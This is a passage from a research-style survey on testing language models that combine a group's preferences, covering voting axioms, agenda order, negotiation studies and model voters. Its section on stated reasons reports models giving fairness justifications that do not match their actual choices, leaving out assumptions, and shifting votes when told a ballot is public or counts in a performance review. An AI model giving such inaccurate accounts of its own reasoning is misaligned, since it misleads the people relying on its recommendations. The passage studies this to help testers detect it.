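2/(1 + R),

which is 1 when the odds stay the same. A score of 0.5 means that the odds changed threefold, for example because the probability of choosing a over b rose from 75% to 90%.

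Average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o at 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.50. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided cycles in 86% of the sets of three investments that could reveal one, and every other model avoided them in more than 95%.

The study calls independence the weakest of its six axioms, although eleven of the twelve models scored lower on a test that offered them the same investment twice and checked whether they chose each copy equally often. Unlike a violation of independence, a failure on that test cannot change which investment the user ends up with.

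The independence scores exaggerate the practical problem in two ways. A change in the odds often leaves the same option ahead, so the model's choice usually changes only when it is nearly indifferent. The scores also make decisive models look worse, because the same small shift in how a model values two options changes its odds more if it chooses sharply between them. Gemma 4 31B was the most decisive model in the study and Llama 3.1 8B the least, which may explain part of the gap between their scores.

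Upadhyay (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, found the same contrast between pairs and longer lists. Four small open models recommending films violated transitivity in 5–13% of cases but independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30–59%. In 37–65% of cases, they also violated a related condition, which requires that an option chosen from a long list still be chosen after other options are removed. These rates don't show what larger models would do, and the repeat baseline could account for some of the violations.

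Neither study involves a group. A model choosing for a group can violate independence without making a mistake, since the Borda count violates it too. A fairer test for a group is to add an option that everyone ranks last. This leaves first-place votes unchanged under plurality, gives every original option one more point per voter under Borda, and gives each one more win under Copeland. The winner therefore stays the same under all three rules. If the model's recommendation changes more often than in the repeat baseline, none of these rules can explain it.

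### When the order of comparisons decides the winner

Comparing every pair of m options takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten restaurants. A model can instead make nine comparisons by starting with the first two restaurants and comparing each winner with the next restaurant. But as the five-voter cycle shows, the result can then depend on the agenda, which is the order in which the options come up.

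| First comparison | Second comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b, 3–2 | c beats a, 3–2 | c |
| b beats c, 4–1 | a beats b, 3–2 | a |
| c beats a, 3–2 | b beats c, 4–1 | b |

Whichever option comes up last wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. Every comparison in the table is correct, so a more accurate model would not help. Under the first agenda, c wins although four of the five people prefer b to c. This can happen without anyone intending it. An assistant that works through search results from top to bottom is following an agenda set by the search engine.

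If there is a Condorcet winner and every comparison follows the majority, the Condorcet winner wins under any agenda. If the model makes errors, the agenda affects the Condorcet winner's chances. Suppose there are eight options and the model independently gets each of the Condorcet winner's comparisons right 90% of the time. If the Condorcet winner comes up last, it needs to win only once and has a 90% chance. If it is in the first comparison, it has to win seven times in a row, and its chance falls to 0.9⁷ = 48%. In a three-round knockout tournament, its chance is 73%.

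A Condorcet winner can also lose without any errors if the procedure counts the size of each majority. Suppose three people rank a over b over c, and two rank b over c over a. Option a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But if the model compares a and b only with c, a gets 60% support and b gets 100%, so b comes first.

A round-robin tournament with a Bradley–Terry fit may not solve this. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the fit ranks options by their total wins. If the model's choices match the votes, these totals are the Borda scores, which are 7 for b, 6 for a and 2 for c, so b wins again. Some groups will prefer that result because nobody ranks b last. A group that wants the Condorcet winner can use the Copeland rule instead.

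When there is no Condorcet winner, the group needs another way to decide. *BlitzRank* (2026) describes a ranking method that treats the options in a cycle as tied, so a, b and c would tie in the five-voter example. Ranked pairs, which *p-orderings* (2025) reviews, would keep the 4–1 win of b over c and discard one of the two 3–2 results. The winner would be a if the win of a over b is kept, or b if the win of c over a is kept. Option c cannot win either way, though it would win under an agenda that left it until last.

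## Testing Pareto efficiency, monotonicity and consistency

Pareto efficiency means that an option should lose if everyone prefers another one. Monotonicity means that extra support should not hurt the winner, and consistency means that if two groups choose the same option separately, they should also choose it when merged. A tester can check each of these with a handful of ballots. However, as of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested monotonicity or consistency on a language model that combines a group's preferences. In the closest tests of Pareto efficiency, models divide goods or negotiate deals.

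### Planting a dominated option

Suppose five people have ranked restaurants a, b and c. The tester adds a fourth restaurant, d, directly below b on every ballot.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a over b over d over c |
| 2 | c over b over d over a |
| 1 | b over d over a over c |

All five people would rather go to b than d, so a model that recommends d violates Pareto efficiency. Option d still looks like a reasonable compromise because it is nobody's last choice and beats both a and c by 3 votes to 2. The tester should count only recommendations of d as Pareto violations. If adding d makes the model switch from b to a, that may violate independence of irrelevant alternatives instead.

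The tester can make the test harder by listing d first or giving it the name of a famous restaurant. If the model then chooses d, asking it separately how many people prefer d to b helps show whether it misread the ballots or ignored them.

Models may misread the ballots when the group is large. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* asked models how many people in a profile preferred one item to another. With profiles of size 50, GPT-5.2 was always right, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 70%. At size 100, these figures fell to 40%, 57% and 13%. The three models' wrong answers were off by only three to five people on average. Noticing that nobody prefers d may be easier than giving an exact count, but a model that passes with five ballots may still fail with 100.

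The choice of standard also matters when a model's answers vary. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which concerns training methods, defines Pareto efficiency for rules that return probabilities. If everyone ranks b above d, the rule must choose b at least as often as d. This definition is too weak for a group decision, because a model that ignored the ballots and picked at random would satisfy it.

Plurality, Borda and Copeland are Pareto efficient on strict rankings, so a model that chooses d is not applying any of them correctly. With ratings, however, the least-misery rule can violate the stronger version of the axiom. If one diner rates both x and y at 4, and another rates x at 4 and y at 9, both options have a lowest rating of 4 and the rule produces a tie, even though the second diner prefers y and the first is indifferent. A tester who uses ratings should therefore report separately the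 cases in which everyone strictly prefers another option, since the least-misery rule never fails those.

### Dividing goods

Models handle dominance well in small cases where it is explicit. For example, the six open-weight models tested without reasoning on TradeoffBench made no mistakes when the criteria did not conflict. Dividing goods is harder because a better division may require several people to swap goods.

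*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* had four models give each person one object, based on everyone's rankings. The models usually relied on standard procedures, such as letting people take turns choosing their favourite remaining object. Taking turns always gives a Pareto-efficient result if the rankings are strict and the model carries out the procedure correctly, but it may not if the rankings contain ties. Suppose Ana likes x and y equally, and Ben prefers x. If Ana goes first and takes x, Ben is left with y, although swapping would help Ben without making Ana worse off. The models produced fewer Pareto-efficient divisions when the rankings contained ties.

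A violation of Pareto efficiency can also be a deliberate way to avoid envy. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* gives an example with three goods, which one person values at 45, 20 and 35 and another at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets the first good, the second person gets the second, and nobody gets the third, neither envies the other. Throwing away the third good violates Pareto efficiency, because giving it to either person would make that person better off without making the other worse off. But whoever didn't get it would then envy the one who did.

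In two of the study's test cases, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro all discarded a good to avoid envy, as many human participants did. These models are old, but the result shows that a Pareto violation can reflect a view of fairness that many people share. Avoiding envy can't justify choosing d over b for a shared restaurant, because everyone gets the same thing and nobody is better off with d.

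### Negotiated deals

In a negotiation, a deal is on the Pareto frontier if no other deal dominates it. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) analysed a game in which six parties negotiate five issues about a planned sports complex. In the basic version, 77 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to enough parties, and 62 of those were on the frontier. In the version with the most dominated deals, 34 of the 89 acceptable deals were on the frontier.

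These figures describe the game, not the models' performance. They imply that an acceptable deal picked at random would be dominated 19% of the time in the basic version and 62% in the other. García and colleagues do not report how often the deals models reached were dominated.

They did find that the models hardly needed to negotiate. When GPT-4o mini played all six parties, at least five accepted the final deal in 8 of 10 games. When the lead party proposed a deal without hearing from anyone else, this happened in 9 of 10. The rules and the parties' names revealed enough about what each party wanted. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that a model has taken anyone's stated preferences into account.

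Two newer studies measured the deals themselves. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 160 negotiations between pairs of AI agents over a job offer or a supply contract. Each agent had a private table of points for five issues with five possible settings each, which gives 3,125 possible packages. The agents reached agreement in 154 negotiations (96.2%), but only one of those deals (0.7%) was on the Pareto frontier. Picking at random from the packages both sides would accept would have produced a deal on the frontier 1.1% of the time.

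The size of the loss is more informative than the number of dominated deals, because a deal that misses the frontier by a single point counts as dominated. On average, the agents left 20.5% of the available joint value unclaimed, compared with 24.1% for the random packages, so negotiating helped a little. Both sides wanted the same setting on one issue, yet 76.6% of the deals missed it. Dishonesty explains little of the loss, which was 19.5% when the agents had to describe their priorities truthfully and 21.6% when they were allowed to mislead.

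*From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports higher rates of Pareto-efficient deals between buyers and sellers across 160 tasks. Claude's deals reached the Pareto frontier 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4's 14.5%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 0.7% because the study used different tasks and plotted the frontier with a small margin. Only about 8% of each model's deals were both efficient and fairly balanced.

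None of this shows how often an aggregator would choose a dominated option. A negotiating agent has to guess what the other side wants and pursues its own interests, while an aggregator sees everyone's preferences and has no stake in the result. To test aggregation separately from negotiation, a tester could give one model both people's private tables from the same scenarios and ask for a package that suits both. If most packages were still dominated, hidden information could not be the reason.

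### Raising the winner

To test monotonicity, the tester takes an option that the model usually chooses, moves it up on one ballot and asks again in a new conversation. In studies of a single chooser, "monotonicity" instead means preferring an option that is better in every respect, which is closer to Pareto efficiency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports near-perfect scores for monotonicity in this second sense.

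A tester who works with probabilities can raise any option, not just the winner, because raising an option should never make it less likely to win. One pair of prompts also tests lowering the option, since going from the second prompt back to the first lowers it. Holliday and colleagues count violations in both directions.

A language model's violations may be small. In one study of training methods, the typical violation moved an option's probability by 0.05 to 0.1 when a single voter changed a ranking. If a language model's violations were that size, a tester would need about 380 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, and about 1,560 for a fall from 50% to 45%. The tester can first screen many close profiles with fewer runs of each prompt, then repeat the suspicious ones with fresh runs. The tester can also raise the option on several ballots at once,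 which monotonicity allows and which may have a larger effect.

Violating monotonicity doesn't prove that the model made a mistake, because instant runoff, which Australia uses to elect its House of Representatives, violates it too. The 17-voter election described earlier, in which two voters move candidate a to first place, is a good test case because other familiar rules don't violate monotonicity in it.

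| Rule | Winner before | Winner after |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | a | c |
| Plurality | a and b tie | a |
| Borda | a | a |
| Ranked pairs | a | a |

If a model switches from a to c, it may be dropping the option with the fewest first-place votes, as instant runoff does. The tester can check this without changing any ballots, by using profiles where instant runoff and the other rules choose different winners. None of the four rules would explain a switch from a to b, because none chooses b after the change.

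### Fresh decisions and revisions

In real use, people often change their minds after the assistant has made a recommendation, so the model's context includes its earlier answer when it decides again. That answer can anchor the new one, so this is a different test from a fresh decision.

Suppose a model chooses a in 70% of fresh runs, but in only 50% after someone ranks a higher, which clearly violates monotonicity. If the model sees its earlier answer, repeats it 80% of the time and decides afresh in the rest, it chooses a in 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of runs after the change. The fall is then 4 points instead of 20. In general, if the model repeats its answer with probability s, a fall from p to q in fresh runs shrinks from p − q to (1 − s)(p − q). A model that always repeats its first answer would therefore pass every monotonicity test in which it sees that answer.

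A model can also violate Pareto efficiency by anchoring on its earlier recommendation. Suppose it recommends d when Ana prefers d to b and everyone else prefers b to d. Ana then changes her mind, so everyone now prefers b. If the model still recommends d, it violates the axiom, even if it would never choose d when shown the final ballots in a new conversation.

Being asked again can have the opposite effect and make a model abandon a good answer. The tester therefore needs a control in which the model sees its earlier answer and the same ballots. The tester should also run the final ballots in a new conversation. If the result differs from the one in the original conversation, the recommendation depends on the conversation's history as well as on what people now want.

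#### Do models revise more when more peers take a position?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested how four small open-weight models revise their answers, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, then saw its own answer together with messages from six simulated peers, and answered again. The experiment varied how many peers named an answer, and the rest said they were unsure. The table shows how often the models changed their answers.

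| Model | No peers | Six peers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 31.4% | +24.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.3% | 60.2% | +15.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.1% | 13.2% | +4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 39.4% | −4.6 |
| All four | 25.3% | 34.9% | +9.6 |

On average, the models changed more answers when they had more peers, and most of the increase came with the first two. Llama, however, changed fewer answers with six peers than with none. The "no peers" column matters most for designing a test, because the models changed a quarter of their answers even though nobody had suggested another one. They ran at their least random setting, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain this.

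The table doesn't show the effect of growing support for one answer, because the peers who named an answer were split evenly between right and wrong ones. Another part of the study comes closer to measuring that effect. Models corrected 32.7% of their initial mistakes when three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, and 51.5% when all six gave the correct answer. They abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided in the same way, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer.

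Models were therefore more likely to choose an answer when more peers supported it, which is the direction monotonicity requires. But this comparison also removed the disagreement among the peers, so it can't isolate the effect of added support. The questions also had correct answers, so a peer's answer was evidence about which answer was correct, whereas one person's preference for Thai food isn't evidence that anyone else would enjoy it.

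#### Votes with no correct answer

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, a question chosen to have no correct answer. Each model played one of 20 people at a meeting and was assigned a private preference. Before voting, it heard from a few others, all of whom preferred the other fruit. The researchers ran each condition 120 times and averaged the results over both fruits.

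With four such peers, four of the six models gave up their assigned preference more often when the prompt described the ballot as public rather than secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot but conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not conform under any of these conditions. The assigned preferences stayed the same throughout, so a sentence about who would see the vote was enough to change how some models voted.

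This does not test monotonicity either, because each model was casting one ballot, and the prompt said that a majority vote would decide. An aggregator, by contrast, has no assigned preference to give up, and it should often follow four people who agree. The result is still a good reason to keep any description of the audience or the consequences identical in both versions of a prompt.

### Splitting and merging a group

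To test consistency, the tester asks the model to choose for separate groups, finds pairs of groups for which the model usually makes the same choice, then puts both groups' ballots into one new prompt. That prompt should not mention the earlier choices, because a model told that both groups chose b can pass by repeating b without using the ballots.

Some violations of consistency are defensible. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that, with three or more options, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can satisfy consistency. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) looks for the rules least affected by this problem. For exactly three options, it recommends versions of maximin, which chooses the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is narrowest.

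The next example shows how the conflict can appear in a test.

| Group | Rankings |
|---|---|
| Ten people | 3 rank a over b over c, 4 rank b over c over a, 3 rank c over a over b |
| Five people | 3 rank b over a over c, 2 rank a over b over c |

In the group of ten, the majorities form a cycle: a beats b by 6 to 4, b beats c by 7 to 3, and c beats a by 7 to 3. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest result, a's win over b, so b wins. In the group of five, b is the Condorcet winner. But when the groups merge, a beats both b and c by 8 to 7 and becomes the Condorcet winner.

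| Rule | Ten people | Five people | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | b | b | b |
| Borda | b | b | b |
| Ranked pairs | b | b | a |

A model that chooses b for each of the two groups and a for the merged group violates consistency, but it may be following majorities. To test this, the tester can check whether it also chooses the Condorcet winner in other profiles. If the model instead chooses c for the merged group, it can't be following majorities, because 12 of the 15 people prefer b to c.

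The conflict arises only when the tester asks for a winner rather than a full ranking. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) notes that among neutral rules that return full rankings, only Kemeny's rule both puts Condorcet winners first and satisfies the corresponding condition for rankings. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons. In the example, it gives b over c over a for the ten people and b over a over c for the five. Because these rankings differ, the condition doesn't constrain the merged group's ranking, and Kemeny's rule can put a first. If a group needs a full ranking anyway, the tester can compare whole rankings, which is a stricter test.

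Merging also makes the prompt longer, which can cause errors unrelated to how the model weighs preferences. Phi-4, for example, applied stated rules much less accurately once a group had more than 100 ratings. To control for length, the tester can double a group by adding a second person with the same ballot for each member. Consistency requires the original winner to win again. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and ranked pairs all keep the same winner when every ballot appears twice, so if the model changes its choice more often than in its repeat baseline, following majorities can't explain the difference.

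## Checking a model's stated reasons against its choices

Models often justify a recommendation with a reason such as "this is fairest to everyone". This is no evidence that the model applied a fair rule, because a model could give that reason for almost any choice.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
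| Product | 0 | 27 | 28 | 25 |

Option B wins under the additive rule, D under the least-misery rule, C under a rule that multiplies the ratings, and A under the "most pleasure" rule, because it has the highest single rating. A model could therefore pick a restaurant at random and still give a true reason for the choice. For example, it could call B fair because B has the highest total rating, or D fair because nobody rates it below 5.

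Models don't use the word "fair" consistently either. In *Fair Like Us?*, Phi-4 judged every proportional division fair, but judged only 3% of them fair when the prompt gave it a selfish persona.

A model can also write reasons for a judgment it didn't make. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, survey participants scored group recommendations on fairness, satisfaction and consensus. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote short justifications for 890 of these assessments, mentioning individual group members. The resulting 5,318 justifications, about six per assessment, were used to train smaller models. This is a sensible way to make training data, but it shows that a specific and plausible reason can be written after the decision.

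### What written reasoning can show

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), an explanation can be unfaithful by including something that was not part of the real reasoning or by leaving out something that affected the answer. Omissions matter most when testing axioms, since a model that favours the first option on a list is unlikely to say so. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reordering multiple-choice options could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning.

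Some written reasoning affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but that a model can also settle on an answer early and keep writing. Adding up 200 ratings takes some calculation, so a written tally is better evidence that the model used the additive rule than a sentence about fairness is.

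One test, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls necessity, is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model has written that B's total is 12 and C's is 11. With an open-weight model, a tester can change B's total to 10 and let the model continue. It should then recommend C. If it still recommends B, it either corrected for the error or never relied on the totals. This test doesn't work on an explanation written after the recommendation, because later text cannot have influenced the choice.

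### Comparing the named rule with the choices

A more practical check needs only the model's answers. The tester works out what several voting rules would choose on many profiles, counts how often the model's choices match each rule, and compares the best match with the rule named in the model's explanations. Whoever classifies the explanations should not see the choices, or they may read a vague explanation as naming whichever rule fits the choices.

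Profiles like Ana and Ben's are the most useful because every rule picks a different winner. In the case from Du with options A to E, the additive rule and the most-pleasure rule both pick C, so a choice of C doesn't show which of the two a model used.

A model's choices will rarely match any rule perfectly. If its answer changes in a share d of identical reruns, no fixed rule can match more than √(1 − d) of its answers on average. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 20.4% of its recommendations in Du's reruns, so a fixed rule could match at most about 89% of them on average. Arithmetic mistakes can lower the match further. To estimate how much, the tester can tell the model to apply the rule it named to the same profiles and count the errors.

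A model may be biased even if every explanation fits its choice. When the additive and least-misery rules disagree, a model that always picks Ana's favorite can cite the highest total or the highest minimum, whichever helps her, and describe the ratings correctly every time. The tester should check whether the model names the same rule across profiles. If the rule changes, swapping the names will show whether the model chooses it to favor a particular person.

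### Changing only what the explanation calls decisive

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a counterfactual check in *Position*. The tester changes the factor that was decisive in the model's reasoning, runs the new prompt, and sees whether the model behaves as its reasoning implies.

Suppose Ana rates restaurant x at 8 and y at 3, while Ben rates x at 4 and y at 10. A model recommends x and explains that x's lowest rating is higher than y's. The tester then raises Ana's rating of y from 3 to 5 and changes nothing else. The lowest rating is now 5 for y and 4 for x, so the model should switch to y if it follows its stated reason. If it still recommends x, that reason does not predict its choices. It may be siding with Ana, who still prefers x.

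The tester should also change things the explanation leaves out. Swapping the two names or listing y first should make no difference to a model that only compares minimum ratings. As in the axiom tests, the tester needs to run each version several times in new conversations and compare the results with the repeat baseline.

Passing these checks shows that a model's stated reason predicts what the model will do when the ratings change. It doesn't reveal what happened inside the model, but for most groups, being able to predict the model's choices is more useful. Pres and colleagues note that researchers have mostly used such checks to evaluate models, and they argue for training models to pass them as well.

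### Explanations of group recommendations

The most direct study of the question is *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, which Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile published in July 2025. They generated 1,500 groups of four people with random ratings from 0 to 100, using 25 items for 500 of the groups, 50 for another 500 and 75 for the rest. Four fairly small models received the ratings but no rule for combining them. They had to return a top ten and explain their procedure in terms that someone who knew nothing about recommender systems could understand.

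The researchers compared each top ten with the top tens that four known rules would produce, using a score that weights the top places more heavily. A score of 1 is a perfect match. In the table, the first number is for 25 items and the second for 75.

| | Additive | Most pleasure | Least misery | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.69 |
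| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.72 |
| Random list | 0.67 / 0.41 | 0.66 / 0.42 | 0.67 / 0.43 | 0.67 / 0.40 |

Every model did better than a random list. Llama, Mistral and Phi-4 generally came closest to the additive rule, and Gemma to the "most pleasure" rule. But the scores for different rules are close together, partly because an item with high ratings does well under all of them.

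The researchers then used keywords to sort the explanations into categories, and one explanation could fall into several. The sorting agreed substantially with a manual check of 100 explanations. The next table shows the percentage of explanations in each category, again for 25 and 75 items.

| | Averaging ratings | Undefined popularity | Similarity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 74 | 76 / 23 | 26 / 75 | 15 / 6 |
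| Mistral NeMo 12B | 67 / 78 | 25 / 22 | 1 / 1 | 11 / 64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74 / 79 | 24 / 18 | 5 / 1 | 27 / 26 |
| Phi-4 14B | 97 / 94 | 2 / 6 | 0 / 1 | 28 / 46 |

Everyone rated every item, so averaging gives the same ranking as the additive rule. Phi-4's explanations therefore fit its lists fairly well. Gemma's explanations usually described averaging too, but with 25 items its lists were closer to the "most pleasure" rule's rankings. "Undefined popularity" covers sentences such as "I recommended the most popular items", which don't specify how the model measured popularity.

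Llama's explanations became more specific as its lists moved away from the additive rule. With 25 items, its lists matched that rule better than any other model's, but three quarters of its explanations cited popularity without defining it. With 75 items, three quarters mentioned averaging, but the match had fallen from 0.92 to 0.77. Part of that drop came from the longer list, since random lists also scored lower. As a share of the distance between a random list and a perfect match, Llama's score still fell from 76% to 61%.

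The claims about diversity are also odd, because the items had only numbers, with no titles or descriptions, and it is unclear what the models could have diversified. Waterschoot and his co-authors suggest that the models may have combined several criteria, which would explain why their lists departed from the additive rule. Mistakes in averaging could also explain it, since Phi-4 applied stated rules much less accurately to large groups in the same researchers' other study. Whether a group's members had similar or conflicting tastes made little difference to the lists or the explanations.

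The study compares averages, so it doesn't show how many individual explanations were false. The models are also small and more than a year old. Running the same comparison answer by answer on current models would be an improvement.

### Assumptions that models leave out

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Wang found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B tended to compare bundles by their best item when the stated preferences did not settle which bundle was better. They also checked whether the models' answers stated this assumption. Depending on the model, 70–100% of the answers used it without stating it, and at most 17% stated it.

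Counting answers as acceptable if they stated the assumption raised the share of acceptable answers from 10% to 23% for Gemini, from 3% to 20% for Claude and from 17% to 20% for GPT-5.2. GPT-OSS stayed at zero. Letting the models write code did not help, because they built the assumption into the program. Rewriting the question as a choice between real dishes made almost no difference for the two models tested that way.

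A similar assumption can affect a vote count. The researchers asked the models how many of 50 people preferred one option to another when some ballots left options out. Among the wrong answers, 89% of Gemini's, 83% of GPT-5.2's and 43% of Claude's matched the count produced by ranking unlisted options below listed ones. This convention is reasonable, but someone who leaves out a restaurant they have never heard of may not dislike it, so the group should know which convention the model used.

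### Naming a standard and missing it

Hosseini and his co-authors also gave models several possible allocations or pairings, each meeting a different standard, and asked which they preferred. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each response and identified the standard that the tested model seemed to be aiming for. The chosen option often failed to meet that standard, especially when people's rankings contained ties or gaps. A human who classified 36 of the responses largely agreed with Gemini.

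Models often answered wrongly even when the question named the standard. In one test, none of the proposed solutions met the named standard, and the models could answer "none of the above". GPT-5.2 gave that answer 61% of the time, Gemini 59%, GPT-OSS 56% and Claude 3%. When a model wrongly picked an option, that option nearly always met a weaker version of the standard.

Models can also name a procedure without carrying it out. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to pair the members of one group with those of another so that no two people from different pairs liked each other at least as much as their own partners. With ten people in each group, it found such a pairing in 49 of 60 attempts where one existed. With 30 in each group, it succeeded in one of 60 attempts. It still named the correct algorithm, but typically stated a result without working through the steps.

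The standard a model endorses can also depend on how someone asks. In one case from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, only one division of the goods made everyone equally happy. When asked to produce the fairest division, GPT-4o proposed this one only once in 100 attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did, but both chose it more than 80% of the time from a list of options. Choosing an equal division from a list is therefore weak evidence that a model will produce one itself.

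These tasks are harder than choosing one restaurant, so the error rates may not apply to simple group choices. Still, the errors show why a tester should compare the result with the named standard, even when the explanation uses the right technical term.

### When a justification is enough

An explanation can justify a choice without describing how the model reached it. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025) argues that explanations for groups need to mediate between members' preferences and justify the trade-offs. One of its example explanations is that a restaurant is recommended because it has the highest average rating. Anyone with the ratings can check whether the restaurant has the highest average, but it could have the highest average even if the model guessed.

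That is enough when the group agreed beforehand to choose the highest average. The recommendation is then correct by the group's own standard, and how the model reached it hardly matters. Similarly, people can check the steps of a proof without knowing how anyone found them. But someone has to check the answer. When told that it could report that no solution existed, GPT-5.2 did so in 29 of 30 pairing problems that had none, with 30 people on each side. Hosseini and his co-authors count these conclusions as correct, but under the same prompt GPT-5.2 also failed to produce a pairing in 28 of 30 problems that did have a solution, so its conclusion alone was almost no help in telling the two kinds of problem apart.

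A model's justification is not enough when the model also chose the rule behind it. With Ana and Ben's ratings, every restaurant wins under some rule, so the model could give a true reason for choosing any of them. The group therefore needs evidence of how the model chooses between rules, which only its behaviour across many profiles can provide. A justification also fails when it leaves out the trade-off, as when GPT-6.1 Sol settled 29.8% of TradeoffBench's text conflicts without declaring one. If the reason depends on how the model interpreted free-text messages, members can't check it until they see that interpretation.

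Leaving details out of an explanation can be justified. Telling the whole group that Ben's low rating ruled out a restaurant may embarrass him. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* suggests describing the preferences of the group as a whole, which protects privacy but can make the recommendation less clear. A group that wants both privacy and clarity could show everyone the general reason and let one trusted person check it against the individual ratings.

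## Using language models as voters

When models only cast ballots and a fixed rule counts them, the rule's axioms constrain how ballots are counted, not how the models vote. If the models favour whichever option they see first, even a neutral rule can return a winner that depends on the order in which the options were listed.

### How list order affects a neutral rule

Approval voting, in which the option with the most approvals wins, is anonymous and neutral. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, show how list order can still decide the result. Voters in their model look at the options one at a time and approve an option only if they find it acceptable and like it more than everything they have already seen, so a good early option becomes an anchor that later options have to beat.

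Suppose five voters find both a and b acceptable. Two prefer a and three prefer b.

| Shown first | The two who prefer a approve | The three who prefer b approve | Approvals | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a only | a and b | a 5, b 3 | a |
| b | a and b | b only | a 2, b 5 | b |

Both rows have the same preferences and a correct count, but the option listed first wins in each. The rule is still neutral, but the aggregator made up of the voters and the rule is not. If a and b trade places in everyone's preferences but the list still starts with a, then a wins again, although neutrality requires b to win. A tester should therefore start from the preferences the voters are supposed to express, not the ballots they cast.

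Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a rule *anchor-proof* if the order of presentation never changes the result. Let A(p, σ) be the ballots that voters with preferences p cast when they see the options in the orders σ, which may differ between voters. The condition is

F(A(p, σ)) = F(A(p, π)) for all preferences p and all orders σ and π.

They prove that, with three or more options, only a constant rule, which returns the same result regardless of the ballots, is anchor-proof. If a rule is not constant, some voter can change the result by switching between two ballots that share an option, while everyone else's ballots stay the same. Suppose this voter likes the shared option best and finds everything on both ballots acceptable. One order of presentation then leads the voter to cast the first ballot and another leads to the second, so the order changes the result even if no other voter is biased.

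No better counting method can solve this problem, but the problem does not arise in every election. For example, order has no effect on voters who find only one option acceptable. Showing the options in random order removes the advantage of position on average, but the order drawn can still decide a particular election. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou also show that someone who knows nothing about the voters' preferences cannot safely exploit the order under approval voting. This is less reassuring with model voters, because whoever writes the prompts chooses the order and often knows the preferences.

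### An early experiment with model voters

This theory assumes anchoring based on research about people. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) tested how list order and other ballot features affect language models. They started from an online experiment in which 180 university students in Zurich voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 city projects. They then had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B cast 180 ballots in each condition.

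The voters used four kinds of ballot: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, distributing ten points among projects, and ranking five. In some conditions each model also received a persona, a short description of one student's district, interests and priorities taken from a survey.

In the table, Kendall's τ compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), with 0 meaning no relation. Overlap between two ballots is the number of projects on both divided by the number on at least one.

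| | People | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of projects approved | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Average τ between kinds of ballot | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| τ with people's overall ranking, no persona | – | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| τ with people's overall ranking, persona | – | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Overlap with individual people's ballots, no persona | – | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Overlap with individual people's ballots, persona | – | 0.30 | 0.21 |

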